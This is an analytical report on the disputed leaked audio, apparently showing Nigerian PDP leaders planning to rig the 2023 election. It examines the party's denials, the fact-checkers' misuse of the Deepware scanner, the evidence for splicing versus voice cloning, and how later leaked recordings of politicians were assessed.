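# The leaked Atiku Abubakar vote-rigging audio of February 2023

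## The recording, the election and the party's denials

On 24 February 2023, the day before Nigeria's presidential election, an audio recording spread on social media in which three leaders of the opposition Peoples Democratic Party (PDP) seemed to plan to rig the vote. The voices resembled those of Atiku Abubakar, the party's presidential candidate, his running mate Ifeanyi Okowa, and Aminu Tambuwal, who directed the campaign. The PDP called the recording a fake the same day, and two Nigerian fact-checking organisations agreed. The party's spokesmen gave different accounts of how it had been made.

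### The election

President Muhammadu Buhari of the governing All Progressives Congress (APC) was finishing the two terms that the constitution allows. *Nigeria Elections 2023*, a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the field at about 18 candidates. The main contenders were Bola Tinubu of the APC, a former governor of Lagos State; Atiku, a former vice president; and Peter Obi of the Labour Party (LP), a former governor of Anambra State. Tinubu won. Atiku called the election "neither free nor fair", according to JURIST's *Nigerian presidential candidate Atiku Abubakar criticises the Nigerian elections as undemocratic* (2023).

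Okowa was governor of Delta State in the south. Tambuwal was governor of Sokoto State in the north-west and a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. He had lost the PDP's 2018 presidential nomination to Atiku. One of the voices in the recording uses Atiku's traditional title, Waziri Adamawa.

The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC), which runs Nigeria's elections, used the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS) in 2023 to check voters' fingerprints or faces at polling units. INEC's chairman, Yakubu (2023), explained in *Improvements in Election Result Management in Nigeria* that the device also records the number of accredited voters, stores an image of the unit's result sheet and transmits it for collation. This makes it harder for officials to report more votes than there were voters, or to alter a result on its way to the collation centre. However, many presidential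 results took close to a day to appear online, as Michigan Public (2023) reported, and opposition parties blamed the delay on political pressure on local INEC officials to falsify the results.

Accusations of rigging are common in Nigerian politics, and leaked recordings are often used to make them. In 2015 the news site Sahara Reporters published a recording about an alleged plot to rig the governorship election in Ekiti State. The governor, Ayodele Fayose, said someone had recreated his voice with software, according to Global Voices' *Bombshell election rigging allegations make Ekitigate a trending topic in Nigeria* (2015). Nyesom Wike, then governor of Rivers State, also blamed audio software for a clip in which he seemed to threaten an electoral official, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Audio clip on me sponsored by APC, says Wike*. In 2019 a spokesman for the Buhari campaign released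 audio of Atiku's spokesman conceding that victory was "practically impossible" without rigging, as quoted in Sahara Reporters' *Atiku's campaign spokesman says victory practically impossible* (2019). A few weeks before the 2023 vote, a former associate released a recording of Atiku describing how he had set up companies for nominees of Olusegun Obasanjo, the president he once served under, as Peoples Gazette reported.

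### What the voices say

The Conclave's *Leaked Audio Of Atiku, Okowa And Tambuwal Plotting How To Rig* gives a full transcript that attributes each line to a named speaker. These attributions are disputed, so "the Atiku voice" below means only the voice that the transcript labels as Atiku.

The Atiku voice opens the conversation by proposing to "bring in the INEC". The Okowa voice says they should do so without creating suspicion, and the Tambuwal voice suggests that they strategise. The Atiku voice then asks for a technology or loophole that will make sure they "emerge", which means win in Nigerian political English. The Okowa voice offers to "provide for" INEC officials from the polling units up to the ward collation centres. The Atiku voice asks for money to go to INEC's state offices too, and for officials to avoid BVAS, because "we have seen" what it led to in Osun. The Okowa voice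 then proposes using the central bank "to share the money".

The exchange then becomes disjointed. The Tambuwal voice talks about regional voting blocs and its own record of election wins. The Okowa voice warns against acting "in disregard of normal rule", but then says INEC officials must take instructions from PDP agents and the outcome must be "skewed in favor of PDP". At the end, the Atiku voice asks whether they can win "even with BVAS", and the Okowa voice thinks so, although the plan a few lines earlier was to avoid BVAS.

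The line about the central bank was topical because the government was replacing the country's high-value banknotes and cash was scarce. About two weeks before the vote, INEC's chairman asked the bank to relax its withdrawal limits, since transporters and others expected payment in cash (The Guardian Nigeria's *INEC chair meets Emefiele, demands concessions for election operations* (2023)). The bank's governor promised INEC the money and said the bank had stored election materials and moved them in its armoured vans (Nairametrics' *Emefiele assures CBN will not frustrate the 2023 elections* (2023)). The PDP had also defended the new banknotes as a good-faith policy (Blavatnik School of Government's *Cash politics*). A listener could therefore easily connect the party, the bank and INEC. But an opposition party had no authority over the central bank, and nobody in the recording explains how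 it would get the bank to hand out bribes.

The line about Osun is odder, because the PDP won the state's governorship election on 16 July 2022 with BVAS in use. Its candidate, Ademola Adeleke, took 403,371 votes and beat the APC incumbent, Gboyega Oyetola. Leadership reported that Oyetola went to court, alleging over-voting and that INEC had bypassed BVAS. Adeleke told Arise News, in *Adeleke*, that without the device his opponents would have rigged him out again. Atiku celebrated the result the next day (Peoples Gazette's *I love Osun residents; they've started nationwide referendum to remove APC* (2022)). In August, his camp argued in a report by THISDAY (2022) that electronic transmission had worked in Osun and needed no fixing. Tinubu was the presidential candidate who publicly doubted BVAS, in remarks that Peoples Gazette's *2023* (2022) covered that December.

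If the line about Osun is a complaint, it fits the APC's experience better than the PDP's. A PDP politician did have a reason to resent the BVAS records for a few weeks, however, because an election tribunal annulled Adeleke's victory for over-voting in late January 2023 and the Court of Appeal restored him only in March. Alternatively, the words may originally have been praise for BVAS, spoken in a quite different setting.

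The reference to the Osun election means the line was spoken on or after 16 July 2022, and it could have been as late as the day the clip appeared. *Atiku Abubakar* (Addeh, 2022) excerpts an interview that Atiku gave in July 2022, but that interview is not the source of the line. In it, he mentions Osun only to belittle the Labour Party's showing, and he says of INEC, "so far so good".

### How it spread, and when the party answered

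The earliest traceable posts are two tweets dated 24 February. Shibayan (2023) reproduced both in *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*, written for the fact-checking desk of the news site TheCable. One urged followers to "Retweet Aggressively" and described a battle involving the APC, the PDP and INEC. The other announced a leaked voice note about rigging "tomorrow's election". Neither named a source for the audio. Shibayan attributed the sharing to supporters of other political parties and estimated the audience at "thousands" based on the tweets' view counts, but gave no figure for any tweet. The clip also circulated on WhatsApp, where people outside a chat cannot count listeners, and The Conclave transcribed it from a Facebook video.

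Outlets disagree on when the first denial came. Arise News' *Ignore Fake Audio in Circulation, Atiku Tells Nigerians* dates the statement by Atiku's aide Phrank Shaibu to Thursday, which would be 23 February. TheCable's *'Height of desperation' — aide asks Nigerians to ignore 'manipulated' audio about Atiku* and BusinessDay carry the same statement but date it to Friday. Friday is almost certainly right, because Shaibu refers to "barely 24 hours to the poll", including in the Arise News version, and the poll opened on Saturday morning. *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections*, a fact-check by the Centre for Democracy and Development, also reports that the audio began circulating on Friday. Copies may have passed through private WhatsApp groups earlier, but nothing public shows it.

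The party's national spokesman, Debo Ologunagba, also issued a statement on Friday, according to *PDP denies purported audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning how to rig* (Oloniruha, 2023). It is unclear which of the two men spoke first.

### Splice or clone

A forger can make such a recording by splicing or by voice cloning. Splicing means cutting and joining real recordings of a person so that they seem to say something they never said. The forger needs a stock of recordings, which is easy to find for a politician, along with ordinary editing software and some patience. The main limit is vocabulary, because the forger has to omit any word the target never said on tape or borrow it from another speaker. Voice cloning means using a machine-learning model to generate new speech in a particular person's voice. With samples of the voice and access to a cloning tool, the forger can generate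 any words in that voice. In this report, a deepfake is audio or video that someone has generated or altered with machine learning. This definition includes voice clones but not hand-made splices, though some writers use the word for any convincing forgery.

In the statement, which Leadership (2023) printed at length, Shaibu described the recording as "a montage of speeches" that the three men had given "since last year", manipulated and pieced together. He also said artificial intelligence could make even dead people seem to deliver speeches, but this was more a comment on the times than an account of how this clip was made. As his main evidence, he said Tambuwal would not call Atiku by his full name in a private conversation.

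Ologunagba said the recording's makers had used artificial intelligence to "clone and mimic the voices of our leaders" (Ukaibe, 2023, *We Won't Be Distracted By Fake Audio Of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal*). He said the speed and pitch had been manipulated and the waveforms distorted. He also found it laughable that men who knew one another would keep using their names.

Ndubuisi Ekekwe, a technologist based in Lagos, also said that someone had used AI to clone Atiku's voice. A separate article in Leadership (2023) named two commercial services that could do this, Respeecher and Resemble.ai, and reported that an expert had found "irregularities" in the recording, but did not list them. The Eagle Online (2023) extended the claim to all three voices, although the sentence it quotes from Ekekwe mentions only Atiku. Both articles explain that analysis of waveform and frequency can expose synthetic speech,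 but neither reports a measurement of this clip to support Ekekwe's expert opinion.

Splicing and voice cloning leave different traces. A splice should have joins, such as background noise that changes from phrase to phrase, pauses in the wrong places, or intonation from another sentence. The strongest evidence of a splice is the original speeches, which someone can find. A clone has no originals and can have an even background and fluent sentences, so an analyst has to look for small irregularities that the model leaves in the sound. A forger could also combine the methods by cloning only the words that the real recordings lacked.

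Judged this way, Ologunagba's evidence does not favour his own conclusion. Editors routinely change the speed and pitch of real recordings to make pieces fit together, so those signs are at least as consistent with a splice. The names fit a splice better. Someone writing a script for cloned voices might insert names to show listeners who is talking, but could as easily have written natural forms of address. Someone cutting up interviews has to use the names as they were spoken, and politicians tend to use a colleague's full name when talking to journalists.

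In one such interview, Tambuwal spoke to the newspaper Sunday Trust around January 2022, when he was weighing his own presidential bid. 365Daily's *How Nigerian President will emerge in 2023* reprinted the text, and Daily Trust's *2023*, an article on his chances in the coming party primary, quotes from it. Many of the Tambuwal voice's lines appear in the interview nearly word for word.

| Tambuwal voice, in The Conclave's transcript | Tambuwal, in 365Daily's reprint | What he was discussing in the interview |
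|---|---|---|
| "It depends on certain fundamentals and indices" | the same words | whether a southern PDP candidate could win |
| "only two options clearly from two regions" | "only two options from two regions" | the same |
| "the process that will bring in one of our best" | the same words | whether he would accept the vice presidency |
| "I have won my elections 5 times consecutively" | "I have won elections five times consecutively" | his changes of party |
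| "I am with you on this one" | "I was not with you on this one" | his break with a former governor |
| "I try as much as possible to do my work" | the same words | whether national politics distracted him from Sokoto |

Six or more of these phrases appear in a short recording, and several of them answer questions that nobody in the recording has asked. Politicians do repeat themselves, so one or two phrases would prove little, but this many are hard to explain as habit. The interview also explains why the conversation stops making sense at one point, where a remark about northern and southern candidates appears as a reply to a proposal about the central bank. The dates do not fit a single meeting either, because Tambuwal gave these answers about six months before the Osun election that the Atiku voice mentions.

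All this supports Shaibu's claim that the clip is a montage, including his "since last year". A forger with a cloning tool could have typed in phrases from an old interview, but would have had little reason to, because the tool could have produced a plain confession. But the match is between printed texts, and newspapers tidy up quotes. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the clip with a recording of the interview. Neither TheCable's fact-check nor CDD's mentions the interview.

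It also covers only one of the three voices, and the least incriminating one. The Tambuwal voice never mentions INEC, BVAS or money. Those mentions come from the Atiku and Okowa voices, whose lines have no known source. Some of those lines could have come from innocent conversations. The Okowa voice's remark that INEC needs money "to run their normal processes," for example, would seem ordinary in an interview about election funding. But a wish to "rig the elections" would have drawn notice in such an interview, so a forger would have had to get those words some other way.

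The PDP's two spokesmen also disagreed about who was to blame. Ologunagba accused the APC of hiring hackers, while Shaibu blamed propaganda from both the APC and the Labour Party. Neither offered evidence. Shaibu asked the police to pursue the recording's makers under section 123 of the Electoral Act 2022, which punishes false statements about a candidate's character with a fine of up to 100,000 naira, six months in prison, or both. The news reports of these accusations included no reply from the APC, the Labour Party or INEC, and did not quote Okowa or Tambuwal.

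## The fact-checks of 24 February 2023 and what their tests could show

TheCable and the Centre for Democracy and Development (CDD), a non-profit, published their fact-checks on the same day as the PDP's denials. TheCable's fact-checking desk had eight full-time journalists. The Reuters Institute (2023) reported that CDD had 12 to 20 journalists checking election claims, largely with British government money. Both TheCable and CDD judged the recording fake and cited a percentage from Deepware, an online deepfake scanner. Deepware examines faces in video, so its percentages are almost no evidence about a voice.

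### What the two organisations reported

In TheCable, Shibayan called the recording a "deepfake" and quoted Merriam-Webster's definition, which covers any recording convincingly altered to misrepresent a person. Shibayan described a splice of clips from earlier speeches, which fits that definition even if it was made by hand. As evidence, the article cites the incoherent conversation, unusual pauses, varying background noise, and a voice saying "rig" that belonged to none of the three men.

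Shibayan then reported that Deepware had shown the audio to be doctored, and that "further checks" had found it "manipulated by over 90 percent". Shibayan did not explain what these checks were. The figure probably also came from Deepware, the only tool Shibayan named.

CDD Fact Check gave less detail. It described its verification in two sentences, reporting that the team ran the audio through Deepware and found that it "was 97% fake". In its verdict, CDD added that the recording is "an ensemble of various audio files" containing the men's voices. It did not explain how it knew this, and a percentage from a scanner could not have shown it. Deepware labels one of its scores "ensemble" because that score combines the results of several models. The writer may have mistaken the label for a description of the clip, but the word choice could also be a coincidence.

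Neither organisation named a speech from which the forger had taken a clip, or said which copy of the recording it had scanned.

The two checks are also not fully independent. Both used the same scanner on the same day, so their readings do not count as two separate pieces of evidence. Both organisations belonged to the Nigeria Fact-checkers' Coalition, an alliance of 12 groups that worked together during the election, according to the Reuters Institute, but there is no evidence that one copied the other.

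There seems to be no third test of the clip. Dubawa and FactCheckHub, two other members of the coalition, do not appear to have published one. Several outlets reported Ndubuisi Ekekwe's opinion that someone had cloned Atiku's voice, but The Conclave's *Technology expert explains how Atiku, Okowa, and Tambuwal's voices were cloned* (2023) nearly matches Leadership's article in wording and has the same quotations in the same order. The outlets were probably working from one circulated statement, so their reports amount to one untested opinion.

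### How Deepware works

Deepware's own documentation and two academic papers describe the process, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The user uploads a video file or pastes a link to a video on YouTube, Facebook or Twitter. The developer page that Deepware provides for programmers has no option for submitting a sound file.
2. The software takes one frame from each second of video.
3. A face detector searches each frame. A second network then turns every face it finds into a list of 512 numbers, with similar faces getting similar lists. Deepware published the code for this step as a library called *dface*.
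4. The software groups similar faces into clusters and discards any face that it does not find consistently, since a stray detection is often a mistake.
5. A classifier scores the remaining faces for signs of manipulation. Deepware trained its classifier on about 100,000 fake and 20,000 real videos from a competition run by Facebook, according to Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2022), in *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service*. It used equal numbers of each during training, so that the surplus of fakes would not bias the result.
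6. The scanner runs several such models and reports a score from 0 to 100 for each, along with a combined score.

Deepware's analysis does not use the soundtrack. The company writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, "We do not detect whether the voice is manipulated". It also says that a video without a face gets the result "no deepfake detected", with a score of 50 percent.

The version of that page quoted here dates from January 2026, so it does not by itself establish what the scanner did three years earlier. But two papers describe Deepware, one from before the fact-checks and one from after. In 2022, Baxevanakis and colleagues described it as a video scanner that works frame by frame. In April 2023, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, described a service that runs a video through four models: Deepware's own; one aimed at the animation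 app Avatarify; one by Seferbekov, who won the Facebook competition; and a combination. Neither paper mentions voice analysis, and in the later FAQ Deepware was still promising to add voice detection. For the scanner to have analysed voices in February 2023, the company would have had to build that feature, leave it undocumented and then remove it.

Users have often misunderstood this. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County page *Deepware Scanner* lists the product as a tool for "Audio, Video, Image", although its own description mentions only videos. A fact-checker with a few hours to work before an election could easily have made the same mistake.

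### Where a score of 97 percent could have come from

If Deepware cannot analyse voices and gives 50 percent when it finds no face, a score of 97 percent needs explaining. Any explanation is inference, because neither organisation published the file it scanned.

The most likely explanation is that the fact-checkers scanned a video. People usually attach a picture to sound when they share it on Twitter or Facebook. The Conclave made its transcript of the clip from a Facebook video, and CDD Fact Check at one point refers to "the video". The picture probably showed the politicians, in which case Deepware would have scored their faces, and the 97 percent would apply to photographs rather than the audio. Frames sampled from a video of a still photograph are nearly identical, so if the classifier is wrong about one, it will probably be wrong about all of them, and averaging will not help. Cropping,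 retouching or heavy compression might cause such an error by resembling the traces of a face swap.

Deepware had apparently made an error of this kind before. In March 2021 Myanmar's military broadcast a video in which a detained politician, Phyo Min Thein, confessed to bribing Aung San Suu Kyi. Many viewers thought it was a deepfake, and some ran it through Deepware, which KrASIA (2021) reported put the chance at about 90 percent. Tech Monitor gave Deepware's figure as 98 percent and reported that Sensity, a rival detector, had found no deepfake. In Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, Sam Gregory of WITNESS, which trains human rights groups in using video, thought a forced confession more likely and attributed the odd visual details to compression. The later essay *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, published by MediaCommons, treats the confession as forced and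 the video as undoctored. The case shows that a score in the nineties can come from a poor copy of a video that is probably real, though one case does not give a false-alarm rate.

The fact-checkers may also have quoted the highest of several scores. Mehta and colleagues had students make fake videos with free tools, then ran the videos through Deepware. Seferbekov's model scored them between 95 and 99, while Deepware's own model and the Avatarify model scored them between 17 and 32. A journalist who quoted only the highest score would report a near-certain fake, even though the lower scores suggested the opposite.

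Alternatively, the fact-checkers may have used a different tool and misnamed it, but two organisations would have had to make the same mistake. Anyone who still has the videos posted on 24 February could test the main explanation by scanning them again. Deepware has released its scanner for download, along with the models it says its website uses.

### Why a score is not a probability

A classifier's score is a number that tends to be higher for fakes like the ones in its training data. It does not measure how much of a recording was altered, as TheCable's phrase "manipulated by over 90 percent" implies, or the chance that the recording is a forgery, as readers may take CDD's "97% fake" to mean. Mehta and colleagues' students got scores of 97 percent and 20 percent for the same video, and those cannot both be the probability that it was fake.

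To get from a test result to a probability, one needs to know how often the test flags fakes, how often it flags genuine clips, and how likely a fake was to begin with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine clips. Out of 200 clips, half of them fake, it will flag 90 fakes and 10 genuine ones. A flagged clip is therefore 90 percent likely to be fake. In general,

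odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of fakes flagged ÷ share of genuine clips flagged).

Here the ratio is 90 ÷ 10, or 9, which turns even odds that a clip is fake into odds of 9 to 1. If only one clip in ten were fake, the same flag would raise the chance from 10 percent to 50 percent.

If the test instead responds only to the picture posted with the recording, not to the voices, it might flag 60 percent of fake recordings and 60 percent of genuine ones, because a forger and an honest leaker would both probably use press photographs of the politicians. The ratio is then 1, so a flag leaves even odds unchanged. A high score doesn't change this, because a genuine recording with the same picture would also have scored 97 percent.

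Repeating the test does not help either, because two runs of the same scanner on copies of the same clip are not independent. Two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise even odds to 81 to 1, or almost 99 percent. With a ratio of 1, even independent tests would leave the odds unchanged.

Even on faces, these detectors vary widely in accuracy. The best entry in Facebook's competition was about 65 percent accurate on unfamiliar videos, according to Tech Monitor. If its errors fell equally on real and fake videos, a video with even odds of being fake would be only about 65 percent likely to be fake after being flagged. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) measured how often detectors ranked a fake above a genuine item, where guessing gives 50 percent, and found that fewer than half exceeded 60 percent. Some commercial products do much better. In *Fit for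 Purpose?* (2025), a test on political deepfakes, the product Incode was right 91 percent of the time and wrongly flagged under 3 percent of genuine items, so a flag from a tool like that would be meaningful evidence about a face.

A detector built for voices would have been the right kind of tool, but this clip would have been hard to assess. GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year* describes tests that WITNESS staff ran on several online detectors in February 2024. One audio detector rated a downloaded copy of a fake phone message imitating President Biden as 74 percent likely to be fake, but rated a recording they made of the message as it played "highly likely real". WITNESS staff also warn that background noise and overlapping speech reduce accuracy. The Atiku clip had noise and had passed through WhatsApp and social media, which compress files.

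Both fact-checkers said that the forger had joined real recordings. A detector of synthetic speech should classify the voices in such a splice as human, and the WITNESS staff caution that these tools may miss editing done without AI. A high score for synthetic speech from a working detector would therefore have been evidence for cloning and against the fact-checkers' explanation.

### What TheCable heard

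TheCable's other evidence came from listening to the recording. This evidence is more relevant than the scanner's score, but Shibayan gave no timestamps, published no waveform and did not say who had listened or what they had compared the voices with.

The incoherence is the easiest point to check, because anyone can read the transcript. In it, the Tambuwal voice answers questions that only a journalist had asked. Private conversations often wander, and a rough transcript makes them look worse, which would explain loose phrasing and changes of subject but not these answers.

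Unusual pauses are weaker evidence. A phone in somebody's pocket or a bad connection produces gaps, and a person leaking a real conversation might cut out the dull parts. Pauses can therefore show that someone edited the recording, but not that the conversation never took place.

Changes in the background noise would be more telling, since people in one room share its sounds. The best innocent explanation is a conference call, in which each speaker has different background noise. But in the lines that Shibayan quotes, the Atiku voice says "that is why we are meeting" and proposes that they "sit down", so anyone defending the recording has to explain the changes as part of an in-person meeting. Phones also suppress noise automatically, which can make the background rise and fall as people start and stop speaking. An analyst would therefore want to know whether the noise changes in the middle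 of one man's sentence, which neither a conference call nor a change of speaker could explain. TheCable did not say where in the recording the changes were.

The most specific claim is that somebody else speaks the word "rig". If this is right, it is strong evidence of tampering, and "rig" is the word a splicer would have had most trouble finding in the men's own speeches. But one syllable is very little to judge a voice by. A man's voice changes when he is whispering or agitated, and a listener who already suspects a forgery will tend to hear one. Listening tests give some reason for caution, though they concern a different task. *A Novel Audio-Video Multimodal Deep Learning Model For Improved Deepfake Detection* cites work by Mai and colleagues in which people were right about audio deepfakes only 73 percent of the time and did not improve much with practice. TheCable could have supported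 the claim by playing the word beside samples of the three men saying similar words. It did use a voice comparison nine days later, on a recording of former president Olusegun Obasanjo that Olagunju (2023) examined in *Circulating audio of Obasanjo, Donald Duke was doctored to mislead Nigerians*.

These four observations are also not independent reasons for the verdict, because one bad splice can produce a pause, a change in noise and a break in the meaning at once.

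### Splicing, cloning and the missing originals

TheCable's observations favour splicing over voice cloning. A forger with a good cloning tool could have made the Atiku voice say "rig" itself, and would have had no reason to let the background change between phrases. A poor tool might have produced an inconsistent voice, but then it would be hard to explain why the recording sounded like the three men at all. In the statement Ukaibe reported, the PDP called the audio a "simulated" recording of its leaders' voices and did not argue that the voices sounded wrong.

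Cloning a voice was possible in early 2023, but cheap tools did not do it very well. Mehta and colleagues gave 39 students about three hours of video of a target person and two hours to make a fake with any tools they liked. Thirteen produced fake audio, mostly with free software. Five reviewers judged that about a third of the clips sounded vaguely like the target and that none sounded close. When the researchers later supplied a free cloning tool, all the clips sounded vaguely like him. A paid service might have done much better. Experts cited by BusinessDay said that a successful clone could take weeks, but that newer tools were shortening the work. The forger of this clip could have taken that long, since most of its lines could have been prepared well before the vote. The state of the technology therefore makes splicing somewhat more likely but does not rule out cloning.

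If the recording is a splice, many of the originals should still be on YouTube or in broadcasters' archives. Nobody appears to have published a side-by-side comparison with any of them, and the printed Tambuwal interview is the only known match. This is a modest gap in the splicing account, because searching for the originals is tedious, the fact-checkers had less than a day, and few people had a reason to keep looking after the election.

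Even if the forger had to add a few words that no interview would contain, those words were not necessarily cloned. TheCable's remark about "rig" would fit a human imitator at least as well as a voice clone.

Without the Deepware scores, CDD's check contains no evidence, and TheCable's relies on what someone in its newsroom heard. The verdict of "fake" is still very probably right, mainly because of the Tambuwal interview. If the Tambuwal voice's lines came from that interview, the three men did not have this conversation, wherever the other two voices came from. But no published test of the clip supports calling it a "deepfake", meaning machine-generated speech.

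## Later election recordings and what was never established about this one

At least three more leaked recordings of politicians spread in the six weeks after the Atiku clip. Fact-checkers traced one to an old upload and compared voices in another. Several detectors gave opposite results on the third. Some of these methods would have suited the Atiku clip better than Deepware did.

### Wike and Obasanjo

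Two days after the vote, people were sharing a recording as proof that Nyesom Wike, the governor of Rivers State, had rigged the presidential election. In it, he seemed to arrange payments to INEC officials. Olagunju (2023), in *Viral audio of Wike ‘strategising to rig elections’ is from 2016*, found part of the audio in a video Sahara Reporters posted on YouTube in December 2016. CDD Fact Check's *Wike strategising to rig 2023 elections as leaked audio claims?* traced it to the same period.

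An older copy is among the best evidence a fact-checker can find, because anyone can check its date. This one proved that the recording had nothing to do with the 2023 election. It did not prove that the conversations were fake, and the federal government had arraigned 23 INEC workers in connection with the 2016 allegations, which Wike denied. CDD also checked the clip for stitching with an unnamed detector and found it "suspicious, but not a deep fake". Stitching would have meant little, since the longer version was openly a compilation of several phone calls.

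Around the start of March, Peoples Gazette posted recordings of two phone calls in which former president Olusegun Obasanjo seemed to urge resistance to the election result. In one he told the singer Charly Boy to "occupy Nigeria". In the other he told Donald Duke, a former governor of Cross River State, that young people should not accept the outcome. Nobody found an older copy of these recordings.

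TheCable tested this clip with speaker embeddings. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. A neural network produces the list after training on recordings of many people, so that two clips of one person usually get similar lists. TheCable did not name its measure of likeness, but the usual one is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The result is 1 when the lists are proportional, and lower the more they differ. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings usually have a few hundred entries.

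Olagunju compared the clip with eight authentic Obasanjo speeches. Every comparison scored below 80 percent, which TheCable called the "generally accepted threshold", and TheCable concluded that someone had doctored the audio. It did not publish the eight scores or name the network.

No single threshold works for every network, because networks spread their scores differently. To set one, an analyst has to see how genuine recordings of Obasanjo score against each other, and how other men's voices score against his, in similar conditions. Here the conditions differed. The eight references came from public functions and national platforms, while the suspect clip was a phone call that Twitter had compressed again. Phone lines remove the higher frequencies, and people speak differently in private than at a lectern. These differences could give a genuine call a low score. They would also lower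 all eight scores together, so eight failures are not much stronger evidence than one. The test needed a genuine phone call by Obasanjo as a control. If that call had also scored below 80 percent against the speeches, the clip's low scores would not have been evidence of forgery.

A high score would not have proved the clip genuine either. A good voice clone imitates the qualities that an embedding measures, and a splice is made from the person's real voice. Three days before TheCable's verdict, PRNigeria's *How Genuine is Leaked Phone Chats of Obasanjo, Charlie Boy, Donald Duke* (2023) reported matches of 91 percent for Obasanjo, 83 percent for Charly Boy and 74 percent for Duke, using free software that it did not name. Despite these scores, PRNigeria concluded that it could not say whether the clip was true or false. On this evidence, its conclusion was more defensible than TheCable's.

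The method could have helped determine whether a fourth person says "rig" in the Atiku clip, although a single syllable gives a network little audio to analyze.

### The call between Obi and Oyedepo

On 1 April 2023, Peoples Gazette's *Peter Obi, in last-minute push for votes, begs Bishop Oyedepo* (2023) published a phone call of about four minutes. In it, a voice like Peter Obi's asks Bishop David Oyedepo, founder of the Living Faith Church, to speak to Christians in the south-west and Kwara before the election. "This is a religious war," the voice says. The clip had more than 10 million views by 10 April, according to BusinessDay.

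Obi's campaign gave conflicting accounts of the recording. The ICIR's *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* reported that Kenneth Okonkwo, a campaign spokesman, treated it as a real "private conversation" and defended what Obi had said in it. Ndi Kato, another spokesperson, called it "doctored", and the campaign's media office called it a deepfake and blamed the APC. Obi's media adviser, Valentine Obienyem, also called it "badly doctored", but accused the telecoms regulator of leaking it, according to Peoples Gazette's *Peter Obi’s spokesman blames NCC for leaked call with Oyedepo* (2023). On 5 April Obi said that the audio was fake and that he had told his lawyers to act.

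Oyedepo told his congregation that he had never campaigned for anybody, and that every party had come to him for prayers and advice. The ICIR treated this as a denial. Peoples Gazette (2023) pointed out that he had not denied the conversation. The newspaper said it had authenticated the recording before publication but did not explain how, and it promised to protect its source.

The technical tests contradicted each other:

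- The Foundation for Investigative Journalism (FIJ) ran the clip through Deepware and reported that nobody had generated or altered it with AI. National Daily's *Obi, Oyedepo trending audio*, which carried the result, cited the use of the same tool on the Atiku clip as a precedent.
- PRNigeria's *Is Leaked Phone Conversation Between Peter Obi and Bishop Oyedepo* (2023) got the same answer from Deepware. It also reported voice matches of 93 percent for Obi and 84 percent for Oyedepo, and said that three experts, whom it did not name, had confirmed the voices.
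- An anonymous Twitter account called Democracy Watchman said that Adobe Premiere Pro, a video editing program, had found four pieces of audio joined together, and that a detector from dessa-oss had found the voices to be AI-generated.
- Silas Jonathan of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development used a product called AI Voice Detector and concluded that the call was a deepfake, according to Chijioke (2025), in *Tips, tools for conducting forensic audio investigations*.

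Most of these results are very weak evidence. Deepware does not examine voices, so its clean result for Obi is no more reliable than its damning one for Atiku. National Daily notes that the audio circulated as an MP4, a format normally used for video, so Deepware may have given a clean result because it found no face.

Democracy Watchman seems to have made a similar mistake. According to BusinessDay, the account used Premiere's "Scene Edit Detection", which looks for sudden changes in a video's picture so that an editor can separate the shots. Four segments could mean only that the picture changed three times. The account also found that the file had been compressed several times, but forwarding a file between apps does that too. The analyst ran a detector from dessa-oss, a GitHub account that hosts separate ones for faces and voices, but BusinessDay does not make clear which.

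AI Voice Detector was the right kind of tool, but when NPR tried it on a set of clips in 2024, it got five wrong and returned inconclusive results for 32, Michigan Public reported.

PRNigeria also checked what the men said. The speaker identified as Obi says he is in Onitsha, and Obi had tweeted on 23 February that he had just arrived there. This fits a genuine call, although a forger could have read the tweet. The campaign's reactions are stronger evidence. TheCable's *Kenneth Okonkwo says leaked audio of Obi, Oyedepo is authentic* reported Okonkwo's defence of the call, and a spokesman would be unlikely to defend the content of a call he knew had never happened. Okonkwo may have assumed the recording was real without asking Obi. But Obienyem's complaint about a leak also makes more sense if there was a call to leak. The two men probably spoke, but it remains unclear whether anyone edited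 the recording.

No court appears to have ruled on it. Peoples Gazette (2025) reported that in September 2025 Tanko Yunusa, who leads Obi's supporters' movement, said Obi had only "reserved his legal options" and that "choosing not to waste years in court does not equate to guilt". Obi does not appear to have withdrawn his denial.

### What nobody established about the Atiku clip

BusinessDay's article on the Obi call also mentions a new video analysis, released on a Tuesday in the first half of April, which suggested that the Atiku clip was a deepfake. The article does not say who made the video or how they reached that conclusion, so the analysis adds nothing to the case for cloning. Democracy Watchman may have made it, since the article mentions it soon after describing that person's tests, but this is a guess.

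Nobody has publicly identified the recording's maker or its first upload. CDD Fact Check says only that "different users" had posted it. Nobody has produced an original file, so it is impossible to tell whether the pauses and changes in noise that TheCable heard were in the original recording or appeared as people copied and compressed the clip. The source speeches are unknown, apart from the printed Tambuwal interview.

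No independent laboratory has published an analysis of the clip either. WITNESS describes a case in which forensic experts used AI detection tools to examine a leaked conversation between "key Nigerian public figures". They could not reach a conclusion because of the recording's low quality, heavy compression and background music. WITNESS's description would fit several recordings, including the Obasanjo and Obi calls, so the case does not show that the Atiku clip was tested.

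On the eve of the election, Osita Chidoka, who directed "voter intelligence and strategy" for the Atiku campaign, said that the PDP was trying to find the source of the audio and would give that person's identity to law enforcement agencies for prosecution, according to Ukaibe. No findings or arrests seem to have been made public. The party may have found nothing, or lost interest once it had an election result to challenge.

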